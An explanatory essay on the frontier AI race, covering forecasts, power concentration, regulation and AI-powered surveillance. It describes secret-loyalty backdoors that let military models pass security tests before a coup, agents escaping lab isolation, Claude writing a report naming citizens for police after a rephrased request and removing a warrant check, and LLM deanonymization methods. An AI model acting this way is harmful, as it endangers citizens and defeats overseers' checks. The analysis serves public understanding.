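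- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described only slightly shorter timelines.
- In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones with no AI.

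The November forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, and the public cannot see the best evidence for it. The low and high ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times, would also lead to very different futures.

### How likely do experts think catastrophe is?

Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ by a factor of more than ten, partly because researchers have asked different people different questions.

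| Who | How researchers obtained the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 published AI researchers, 2023 | AI Impacts survey; not every participant saw every question | Median 5% or 10% for human extinction or similarly severe loss of control over the future, depending on wording |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute; months of exchanging arguments | Median 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
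| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | Median 0.38% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Saeri and colleagues' three-round Delphi study | 16.6% for a catastrophe caused by competition within five years |

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events a few months or years away. Nobody knows whether that skill carries over to a question about 2100. AI researchers know the technology better, but few of them have a forecasting record, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The 16.6% figure can't be compared with the others because it covers much smaller catastrophes.

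Answers varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. In the AI Impacts survey, a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 14% to 19%. The median also changed with the wording of the question, from 5% for a general question to 10% for one that mentioned people's inability to control AI. The general question already covers catastrophes from loss of control, so the narrower outcome can't be more likely, and these answers are impressions more than calculations.

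The surveys also predate the events of 2026, and some specialists have become more alarmed since. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. This is one person's view of what could happen on the present course.

None of these estimates shows how much of the risk comes from racing. To estimate that, researchers would have to ask each expert for two probabilities, one assuming a race and one assuming a slower, coordinated approach. The figures behind Gan's model make that comparison, but they are only illustrative.

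### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with most of this picture. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories, workers and laws had to change too. They argue that a model's ability in tests is weak evidence of its power in the world, since people decide where to use it and are slow to trust it where mistakes would be serious.

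They also think people can control a system that isn't perfectly aligned. An organisation can limit what the system has permission to do, monitor it and keep a way to switch it off, as engineers already do with other unreliable machines. A system that badly misreads its instructions should also fail at small jobs long before anyone gives it a dangerous one. On this view, racing may cause accidents, but each industry can deal with them through its own rules and the ordinary consequences of failure.

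Self-driving cars are a decent example in their favour. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, outlasted Cruise, which had a serious accident in 2023 and later abandoned its robotaxi service. But Cruise wasn't only under pressure from the market. California suspended its permits after the accident, and no US regulator has that power over a frontier model.

The Hugging Face attack supports part of their view and weakens another part. Better conventional security might have prevented the failures, which were largely in isolation and monitoring. But the agents were running in their developer's own test, and the harm reached another company within days without any hospital or bank having to adopt them. Slow adoption protects the public from bad products much better than it protects anyone from what happens inside a laboratory, and AI companies adopt their own models fastest.

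Newsroom America reported that Kapoor was not surprised that models do badly on METR's open-ended tasks, and that he welcomed the attempt to test them. This weakness is evidence against models suddenly taking over research. If it persists, normal institutions will have years to adapt, and racing will matter less. Someone who accepts this view could still want stricter security inside the laboratories, because Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on such controls working.

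### Can developers learn alignment only by deploying?

OpenAI has long argued that it learns to make AI safe by releasing it gradually and correcting what goes wrong. This argument has considerable merit. Nobody working from theory alone predicted a swarm with coordinators and volunteers in any useful detail. Amodei's remark about bacteria implies that researchers need capable models to study, and a company that stopped building them would run out of new evidence.

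But a slower company can release models too, and it should learn more from each one because it would study it for longer before building the next. Racing also gives companies reasons to keep what they learn private, as Anthropic did with its redactions. And people can learn from failures only while they can still recover from them. The argument therefore supports releasing weak systems early much better than it supports hurrying towards strong ones.

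### Does delay prolong the danger from existing systems?

A slower pace also exposes people to today's flawed systems for longer. Suppose existing AI carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month. A year's delay would then add about 1.2 percentage points of risk. The delay would reduce the total risk if researchers used the year to cut the next system's chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, but would increase it if they cut that chance only to 19.5%.

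These numbers are invented, and no one knows the true ones. The balance would also depend on what happened during a delay. Companies can repair existing systems in that time, with better monitoring for example, which makes waiting less harmful. But if factories kept making chips, developers would have far more computing power when the delay ended, and capability could then jump faster than it would have grown without the pause.

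## Does the race concentrate power, and would regulation do so more?

The race is already concentrating economic power, because few companies can pay for the computing power that frontier AI needs, though it has not yet produced a single dominant company. Regulation could increase or reduce that concentration, depending on the rule. Requiring a licence to build advanced AI would protect the companies that already had one, whereas requiring companies to publish test results would mostly help people outside them.

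### Companies, governments and AI systems

A company, a government or an AI system could each end up with too much power, and each would escape different checks.

| Who gains power | Courts | Elections | Markets | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Can fine it or break it up, but slowly | Nobody elects its managers | Customers can leave if a rival's product is nearly as good | Can resign or leak, unless AI does their work |
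| A government | Can rule against it, but need officials to obey | Can remove it, unless it rigs or cancels them | Have little effect, since few citizens can switch countries | Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, unless AI has replaced them |
| An AI system | Can punish its owner, but not the system | No effect | Customers can stop paying for it, while people still control the money | It has none, and other AI systems may side with it |

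One kind of concentration can lead to another. A government might take over the winning company, or the company might come to run much of the government. A human seizure of power could also make a seizure by AI easier, because a ruler who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI would have few people left to help resist the AI if it proved misaligned.

### The price of entry

Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Much of this pays for data centres and chips. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their total could rise by 80% in a year. Three years ago, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) estimated in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that training GPT-4 cost perhaps $100 million, which he thought any of the world's 2,000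 largest companies could afford.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the industry's preference for bigger models benefits the largest firms, which control most of the computing power, the skilled staff and the ways of earning money from the models.

Even a rich newcomer may struggle to buy enough chips. The investor Ben Horowitz said in October that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told him the shortage would last beyond the end of 2028, according to *AI泡沫破了吗？*, 鲍's account of a podcast discussion among four investors. Amazon sells computing power, so Jassy has an interest in saying demand is strong. But if he is right, companies with long contracts and their own data centres will have a large advantage for at least two years.

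The smaller suppliers are financially weaker. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, owed about $35 billion and needed to borrow as much again to honour its contracts. Its bonds yielded about 15%. Another of the investors, Chamath Palihapitiya, calculated from market prices that the company had roughly a 55% chance of defaulting within five years. If companies like CoreWeave fail, AI developers will have to rent from the giant suppliers, some of which also compete with them.

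Still, spending does not guarantee a lead. Amazon is the biggest spender of the four, but its new model, Ergo, passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, The Rundown AI reported in December. Anthropic has the top-ranked public model even though it relies heavily on rented computing power. It also had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to the investors. A newcomer would have to match that with loans or money from patient investors.

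### Signs of competition

The leading companies' public models are close in capability. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the rankings of the independent tester Artificial Analysis on 28 October. By 18 November, Anthropic was first, OpenAI second and another Google model third. Earlier in the year, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #162* had described the parity between leading models as persistent and in need of explanation.

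Customers can also switch easily. The writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2026) writes in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* that many of OpenAI's best customers moved to Anthropic almost overnight after a major update to Claude. Makers of AI gadgets at a trade show told him they could change models with a click if their supplier raised its prices.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further limit the leading companies' power. Doctorow cites a report that the best Chinese ones are about four months behind the best American models. A company that doubled its prices would have to persuade customers that four months of progress was worth the extra money.

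Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2022, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in less than two years. The newest models are more expensive, but they also compete on price. In November, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon matched Anthropic's best public models as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

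This is good evidence against a monopoly, but it is also consistent with an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. Competition between three companies can keep prices low without giving the public much influence over what all three do. The rankings also leave out unreleased models, so they do not show whether one company is further ahead in private.

Investors seem to expect the winners to become much larger. Anthropic planned to tell them it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, about the size of the US economy. Karpf mentions the figure as a boast. It is a sales pitch, and if rivals keep prices low, most of the value will go to customers. But a company that collected even a tenth of it would have revenue comparable to a large state's.

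### Can a small lead become permanent?

Recursive self-improvement could make a lead in AI compound, as Howard argued in 2023. By then, AI was already helping Google improve its data centres and design neural networks. But rivals can also copy the leader, which can narrow the lead.

Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, meaning that B would need six months at today's pace to match A's current models. Each month, A's better AI adds a fraction *b* to the lead. B reduces the lead by a fraction *c* by hiring A's staff, reading its papers and training on its models' answers, a method called distillation. After *t* months, the lead is

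6 × (1 + *b* − *c*)^*t*,

measured in months of work at today's pace.

| Added by compounding each month (*b*) | Removed by copying each month (*c*) | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5% | 0% | 10.8 months | 19.4 months |
| 5% | 5% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5% | 10% | 3.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 15% | 10% | 10.8 months | 19.4 months |
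| 0% | 10% | 1.7 months | 0.5 months |

These percentages are invented, but they show that fast progress widens a lead only if the leader's gains compound faster than rivals can copy them.

A lead can also grow in capability while shrinking in time. If AI doubled B's research speed by the end of the first year, B could do in 5.4 months what would take 10.8 months at today's speed. A would be further ahead than at the start but would have less time to use its advantage before B caught up. The shorter time matters if A wants to do something slow, such as taking over a market, and matters less if A could disable B's computers in a weekend.

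The close rankings suggest that copying has roughly kept up with compounding so far. But copying depends on access. Outsiders cannot distil a private model, and the most capable models are often private. If companies begin to keep their best models for their own research, compounding will become stronger and copying will become harder.

A steady lag can also mean a large difference in ability. At the growth rate METR measured, a model four months behind the leader has less than half the leader's time horizon. Such a model may be good enough to help a customer with a tax return but not to help a government defend itself against the leader's model.

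Rules can change both numbers. A cap on the most capable models would stop A from compounding while B caught up, as in the last row of the table. A freeze on all new training would keep B in second place while it lasted. A ban on distillation or open models would make copying harder, which could turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

### When leaders no longer need people

Rulers have always needed other people's help, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to seize power, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of obedient AI-controlled drones would have given the hardliners a better chance.

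In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could train models with a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to take over.

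Each route bypasses different people. A president with loyal AI does not need the cooperation of soldiers or officials, although the preparations may be visible. A secret loyalty would also be hidden from the government that bought the robots, and perhaps from the company's own employees. Exclusive access is the route most closely tied to the race, because rapid progress makes the best private model far more capable than anything its owner's opponents can use.

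Nobody has attempted such a coup. It would require AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and today's models are not reliable enough. The argument is stronger as a warning about what to prevent than as a forecast. It is also a reason to want several strong developers, since an independent company's AI could help people detect or resist a plot. Racing makes secret loyalties harder to catch because it leaves less time for testing, but merging all the companies into one would make exclusive access much easier to obtain.

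People could also lose power without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people both because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking and boycotting, and because institutions need people. Companies depend on workers and customers, and states depend on taxpayers and soldiers. AI could remove this need even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

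Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI did half of all paid work and its owners kept the pay, workers' share would fall to 30%. Workers would have less to spend, so businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. Strikes would lose their force, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens.

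In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on welfare payments or investments but no longer have much say in the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Either could happen slowly, and economic growth might hide the change.

Oil states partly support the argument about taxes. Several oil-rich monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, probably because its democracy was well established before it found oil. AI wealth may therefore be less dangerous to countries whose courts and elections already work.

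Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, thinks voters would not tolerate widespread economic pain while they could still vote. Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, writes that many people in both US parties already dislike or fear AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI companies' growing wealth also buys political influence. The outcome depends on whether voters act while politicians still need them, which is more likely if the change takes decades than if it takes five years.

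*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a large assumption. If AI could do half of all jobs but then stopped improving, companies and states would still need many people.

Competition contributes to the problem because a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that does not. But this pressure affects every employer, not just the few frontier developers. A limit on new models would give society more time to adapt, but it would not stop a bank or a factory from replacing its staff with existing models.

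### Governments and their suppliers

If a government runs its tax office and armed forces on two or three companies' models, those companies could raise prices, refuse certain uses or withdraw the service. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) warns that an organisation that controls access to the frontier may start to think of itself as the frontier's governor. The essay argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", though it accepts that many of the people in charge are thoughtful.

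Governments can also put pressure on their suppliers. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* includes this episode among the frightening scenarios AI has created. According to Gee's *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (2026), Fable became the first AI model taken offline because of national security measures in June. The government intervened this strongly even though it has no AI statute that lets it block a model.

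These disputes show that the state is still stronger than any one developer. Whether that is reassuring depends on who runs the state, because a government that can force a company to comply can do so even when that company is the last obstacle to an abusive use of AI.

An alliance between the two could be more dangerous than a dispute. Gee also mentions reports that Altman had discussed giving the government a stake in OpenAI, and Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50% tax on large laboratories, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund. A public stake would spread AI's profits more widely. But a government that owned half of a company would lose money by enforcing antitrust law against it, and could more easily get access to its unreleased models. A fund that paid dividends to citizens but gave ministers no vote in company decisions would avoid much of this problem.

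### The case that licensing concentrates power

Howard's argument against licensing starts from the fact that a general-purpose model, like a pen or a computer, can be used for almost anything, including crime, so no test can prove that it will never do harm. A regulator that demands such proof will therefore keep the public from using powerful models directly and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot with filters.

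People inside the licensed companies would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study how it works, use it without filters, and build its successor faster than anyone outside. If AI became extremely powerful, this greater access would give them power over everyone else.

Howard expects ambitious people to respond by seeking jobs at the companies or at the agency that regulates them, while criminals and foreign governments try to steal the models. Because the agency would decide who could build the world's most powerful technology, it might become the most powerful body of all, and the companies it licensed might try to capture it. He thinks this would be very hard to reverse. He would prefer governments to regulate harmful uses, make businesses disclose where they use AI, and protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories.

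Howard was right about the gap in access, but it has opened without a licensing system. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models than the public can use, and the companies themselves decided what to withhold. Licensing could widen the gap and make it permanent, but leaving companies unregulated has not closed it.

Recent events have weakened other parts of Howard's case. He claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them. But the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a rule that applied only to products would not have covered it. He also wrote that "we have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Few people who have followed AI over the past year would put it that low.

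Howard argued that controls on computing power would fail because volunteers could join their gaming computers together to train large models. No such network has produced a frontier model so far. Training this way is difficult because home computers exchange data over the internet much more slowly than chips in one building can.

These objections don't refute his best point, which is that a regulator with a veto over new models could use it to favour friends and punish critics. Safety would be a convenient excuse, because outsiders could rarely check whether a classified danger was real.

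### Who benefits from the rules?

Regulatory capture is easiest when the rules are complicated and the regulator depends on the largest companies for expertise. In 2026, people with very different politics accused the leading AI companies of seeking it.

David Sacks criticized proposals to restrict open models. On a July podcast, he accused Anthropic of trying to avoid competition and warned that calling Chinese open models tainted would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He noted that two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which they could run on their own computers without sending data to China.

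Ben Horowitz, whose firm a16z invests in technology start-ups, also argued that month that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition (*The Fight Over Open Source AI*, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). He worries about a handful of laboratories dominating AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" in an article that *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (Battelle, 2026) quotes.

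These critics have interests of their own. Open models give start-ups an inexpensive base for their products, and Meta would benefit if its rivals had less control over the market. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that Horowitz and his business partner, Marc Andreessen, backed Trump to gain access and power. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence-technology company Palantir, told a conference in September that rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly with too much influence over public policy. He is a more awkward critic for Anthropic because he is an investor in the company and could expect to profit from such an oligopoly.

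Doctorow attacks the same companies from the left. He thinks each must keep building expensive models because its customers will leave as soon as a rival has a better one. The companies could escape this by agreeing not to compete, but that would be illegal, and Chinese open models would still take their customers. A government that believed superintelligence was dangerous could solve both problems by permitting the agreement and banning the Chinese models. In his view, this is why the companies warn about the danger.

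The evidence supports part of this story. Customers can switch easily, the leading companies have asked for permission to coordinate, and a ban on open models would help them. The claim that they need rescuing is less convincing. Doctorow writes that AI companies lose money on every new customer, but the figures the investors discussed put Anthropic's adjusted gross margin at 85% in the third quarter. He distrusts such adjusted figures, with some reason, but they are hard to reconcile with a loss on every customer. Independent investigators also confirmed the Hugging Face attack, so the companies did not invent the danger.

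The terms of a rule are better evidence of whether it would concentrate power than a company's motives for supporting it, because a company can profit from a rule that is also good for the public. A rule that restricts only the most capable models burdens the leading companies most and gives smaller ones time to catch up, but a rule that bans open models far below the frontier, or requires an expensive licence for every developer, mainly protects the leaders.

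### Would limits on chips need a police state?

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes the most serious version of the objection. Its author had a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips and supports some of those controls. But the essay opposes controlling the world's whole supply of computing power, because whoever ran the system could use it to create a permanent authoritarian society. Such a society might contain so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction. If so, a policy that made extinction less likely but permanent tyranny more likely could make the world worse.

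Supporters of strict controls often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already monitor. The essay argues that inspectors can watch a nuclear power station without watching the homes that use its electricity, but AI chips are general-purpose tools, so preventing dangerous uses could mean monitoring many harmless ones. The author spent months looking for a technical way to identify only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

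The amount of monitoring a rule needs depends on what it covers. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which use enough electricity to be hard to hide. An inspector could count the chips at a few dozen large sites without searching anyone's personal computer. That is far less intrusive than the system the essay warns about, though it would give the inspector sensitive information about companies.

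But the burden would grow with time. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. If the number needed fell by half each year, after ten years a developer would need about a thousandth as many, and a rule against that level of capability would have to cover much smaller sites. Limits on large data centres are therefore much easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent one. The law could end them after three years unless the legislature voted to renew them, so that the government had to keep justifying its powers.

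The essay is right that some safety proposals add a danger of their own. But doing nothing is not necessarily safer for liberty, because an unregulated company or government could also use AI to take power, for example through surveillance. Which is safer depends on how strict the controls would be, who would run them and whether courts could overrule that body. A rule that seems reasonable under an accountable government could be dangerous under one that ignores judges.

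### Control and distribution

Barak places these choices on a spectrum from control to distribution, much like Harris's contrast between "Lock It Down" and "Let It Rip". Control helps against criminals and AI systems that escape, while distribution, which for Barak includes more transparency, helps against concentrated power.

If a billion people had an unrestricted model and only one in ten million wanted to use it for a biological attack, that would still be 100 people. Howard answers that most people are good and would use the same models to defend society. Such defense works better for software than for disease, because a company can repair a security flaw in hours, while vaccinating a country takes much longer. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, but is less sure about biological weapons.

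Releasing a model's weights also spreads less power than it may seem to, because a person who downloads a strong model still needs computers to run it. If each copy required eight chips, a company with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies, while most people could not run one. Open weights let small businesses avoid a monopoly price and let researchers examine the model, but they do much less to protect a citizen from a government with 12,500 AI agents working around the clock. In *All Watched Over*, Barak acknowledges that AI has so far grown larger and more centralised, unlike the personal computers that brought computing into people's homes.

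Barak wants restrictions that address "specific measurable risks", and he worries that a pause could entrench the leading companies. He compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons and asked the rest to do without them. A freeze that let the leading companies keep their existing models could have the same effect. But a pause need not work that way. The AI Futures Project's plan for one includes complete openness about research and wide access to AI, which pleasantly surprised Barak.

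Barak's own remedy is to give strong AI to courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens, so that they can supervise a government that is using it too. An AI monitor could read millions of documents, which would make it harder to hide evidence of wrongdoing. An agency could also erase the monitor's memory after an inspection, so officials might safely show it secrets that they would not show to a person. Barak does not want models to leak secrets on their own judgement, because they often know too little about the situation and nobody elected them.

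This is a good proposal, but it has limits. A court with excellent AI still needs officials to carry out its orders, and a journalist cannot inspect a system whose existence is secret. Better tools would make existing checks faster without giving them any new authority. Barak also works for a company that profits from wide use of its models, although he writes that his opinions are his own.

### Rules that spread power

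Transparency is the easiest safeguard to defend against Howard's objection, because it makes the strongest companies share information without giving a regulator a veto. A law could require frontier developers to disclose what their best unreleased models can do, how much of their research those models perform and who may use them without restrictions. Voters and rivals would then know if one company was pulling far ahead. Publishing capability research could also make the race less intense, as in Gan's model, but it would help foreign rivals and criminals too. The public needs to know if a model can design a weapon, but the disclosure can leave out the method.

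Audits let outsiders check what a company discloses. The most useful checks against a coup would be tests for secret loyalties and records of who gave instructions to the most capable models. An auditor with no power to penalize a company may achieve little. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of independent AI testing with bank supervision, because banks listen to their supervisors when serious government penalties back them up. A regulator that can fine a company for hiding information still has much less power than one that can decide whether the company may exist.

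Sacks's complaint that audits are a fixed cost still applies, but a revenue threshold would mostly solve the problem. Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year. That would ruin a start-up with $5 million in revenue, but it would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million and about 0.015% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. A $500 million threshold, as in California's law, would exempt the start-up, and the state could pay part of the cost for companies just above it.

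Antitrust law targets concentration directly. Authorities can block a merger between leading developers, or stop a cloud company from denying chips to its rivals. They can also stop a small group of companies from agreeing on how quickly everyone will get better AI. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

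*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption would be risky, since companies that are allowed to discuss how fast to release models can easily go on to discuss prices. But strict antitrust enforcement could also stop a sincere attempt to slow down. A public law that set the same limit for every company would avoid much of this conflict, because the companies would not need to negotiate the limit in private.

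None of these rules restrains a government that wants to misuse AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI and buy systems for critical work from several independent suppliers. A legislature could also require a minimum number of people to approve certain military and police actions, even where AI could do the work alone. That would be slower and more expensive, but it would keep some people in a position to refuse an order.

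## How does the race make mass surveillance easier?

The race makes mass surveillance easier by lowering the price of software that can understand what people write and do. It also gives a government other suppliers if one refuses to help. But competition between AI companies doesn't explain why governments want to watch their citizens or why the law often lets them, and I think those motives and laws matter more.

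### The cost of reading everything

An agency that wants to watch a whole population has to collect data, match each record to a person, interpret the records, and act on what it learns.

Phones, shops and websites made it cheap to collect data about people before the current race began, and a government can buy much of that data. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that US agencies can purchase detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but some agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not cover data they buy.

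Governments used to need people to interpret the information their surveillance collected. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informants, in a country of just over 16 million people. At the same ratio, a country of 100 million would need about 550,000 employees.

Suppose those 100 million people each send 50 messages a day, each 30 tokens long. That makes 5 billion messages, or 150 billion tokens, a day. A clerk who spent five seconds on each message would get through 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take about 870,000 clerks. At $0.07 per million tokens, the late-2024 price in Stanford's AI Index for a model as good as GPT-3.5, having the model read everything once would cost $10,500 a day, or about $3.8 million a year.

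The real bill would be higher, because the agency would also pay for its instructions to the model, the model's answers and the earlier messages needed to make sense of each new one. GPT-3.5 would also miss a lot. But even a model that cost 50 times as much would bring the total to only about $190 million a year, compared with $8.7 billion for the 870,000 clerks if each earned $10,000 a year.

The calculation assumes that the agency can get the messages in readable form, which strong encryption can prevent. It also ignores the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, it would raise 5 million false alarms a day. A government would need many people to check them, though one that mainly wanted to frighten its citizens might not check them at all.

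AI has changed the last stage least, because arresting people still takes police officers. But an agency with fewer analysts has fewer people who could leak information or refuse orders.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People who post under a false name have long relied on the hours it would take an investigator to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could do the work instead. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and usernames. The agent then searched the web for the person.

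It named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all the rest. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so a million would cost $1 million to $4 million. These people were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues therefore think their method would identify a smaller share of ordinary users, but would not make wrong guesses more often.

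In a larger experiment, they gave a series of language models 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts to match. The system found 45.1% of the matches at a threshold where 99% of its answers were right. An older statistical method, which compares attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. The older method needs neat lists of facts, but a language model can use a remark about a commute or an old job.

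People who write more are much easier to identify. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users by the films they discussed, accepting one wrong match in ten, they found 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Agents also do better than older methods on tidy data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents recovered 79.2% of identities from very sparse film ratings, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. In another test, agents sometimes identified people without being asked to.

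In the newest test, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which a government can run without any company's permission.

Wen and Li then removed the names of people, places and organisations from a sample of transcripts that the models had solved. At least one model still solved 85.3% of them. Telling the models to respect privacy worked better, cutting the success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search. A government running its own copy of a model could also leave the instruction out.

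These were people with a public presence, so the results overstate the danger to a typical person. When Wen and Li tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymized and published, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true figure may be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic has the interviewees' identities to check against. An agency could already identify many people who write at length about an unusual job, but it could not identify everyone.

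### Governments that already use it

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. One was run by a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts, but now has a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan exiles and the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, and its files noted scandals and other weaknesses that officials could exploit.

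In Mali, one consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not switch it off.

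Other groups used Claude to choose targets and recruit informants. An Iranian unit had it analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used it to recruit people in Syria who might report on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies.

Claude refused some of the worst requests, but not reliably. It declined to write a weekly report on potential troublemakers for Chinese police, but when the user rephrased the request, it wrote one that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. It also refused to profile people for the Iranian units, but built many of the tools they used to do so. More time for testing might have prevented some of these failures, although nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that haste caused them.

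Anthropic chose which cases to publish and can see only what happens on its own service. Its account is strong evidence that security agencies find AI useful, but it doesn't show how much more they learned by using it. None of the surveillance cases involved the company's most capable models, so this kind of work doesn't require them.

### Does it keep governments in power?

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance works comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with police purchases of the software. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020, according to ScienceBlog. Police bought more facial-recognition software in the quarter after a protest. A year after buying it, they hired fewer new officers, and more of those they hired worked at desks.

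Police buy the software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though the software caused protests. The economists avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside anyone's control. In places where the police had bought more AI, weather that favours protest led to fewer protests than elsewhere. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference.

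High-resolution cameras alone didn't suppress unrest either, but cameras and AI together reduced the weather's effect by more than half. This fits the idea that the bottleneck was interpreting the footage, which is of little use if nobody can go through it.

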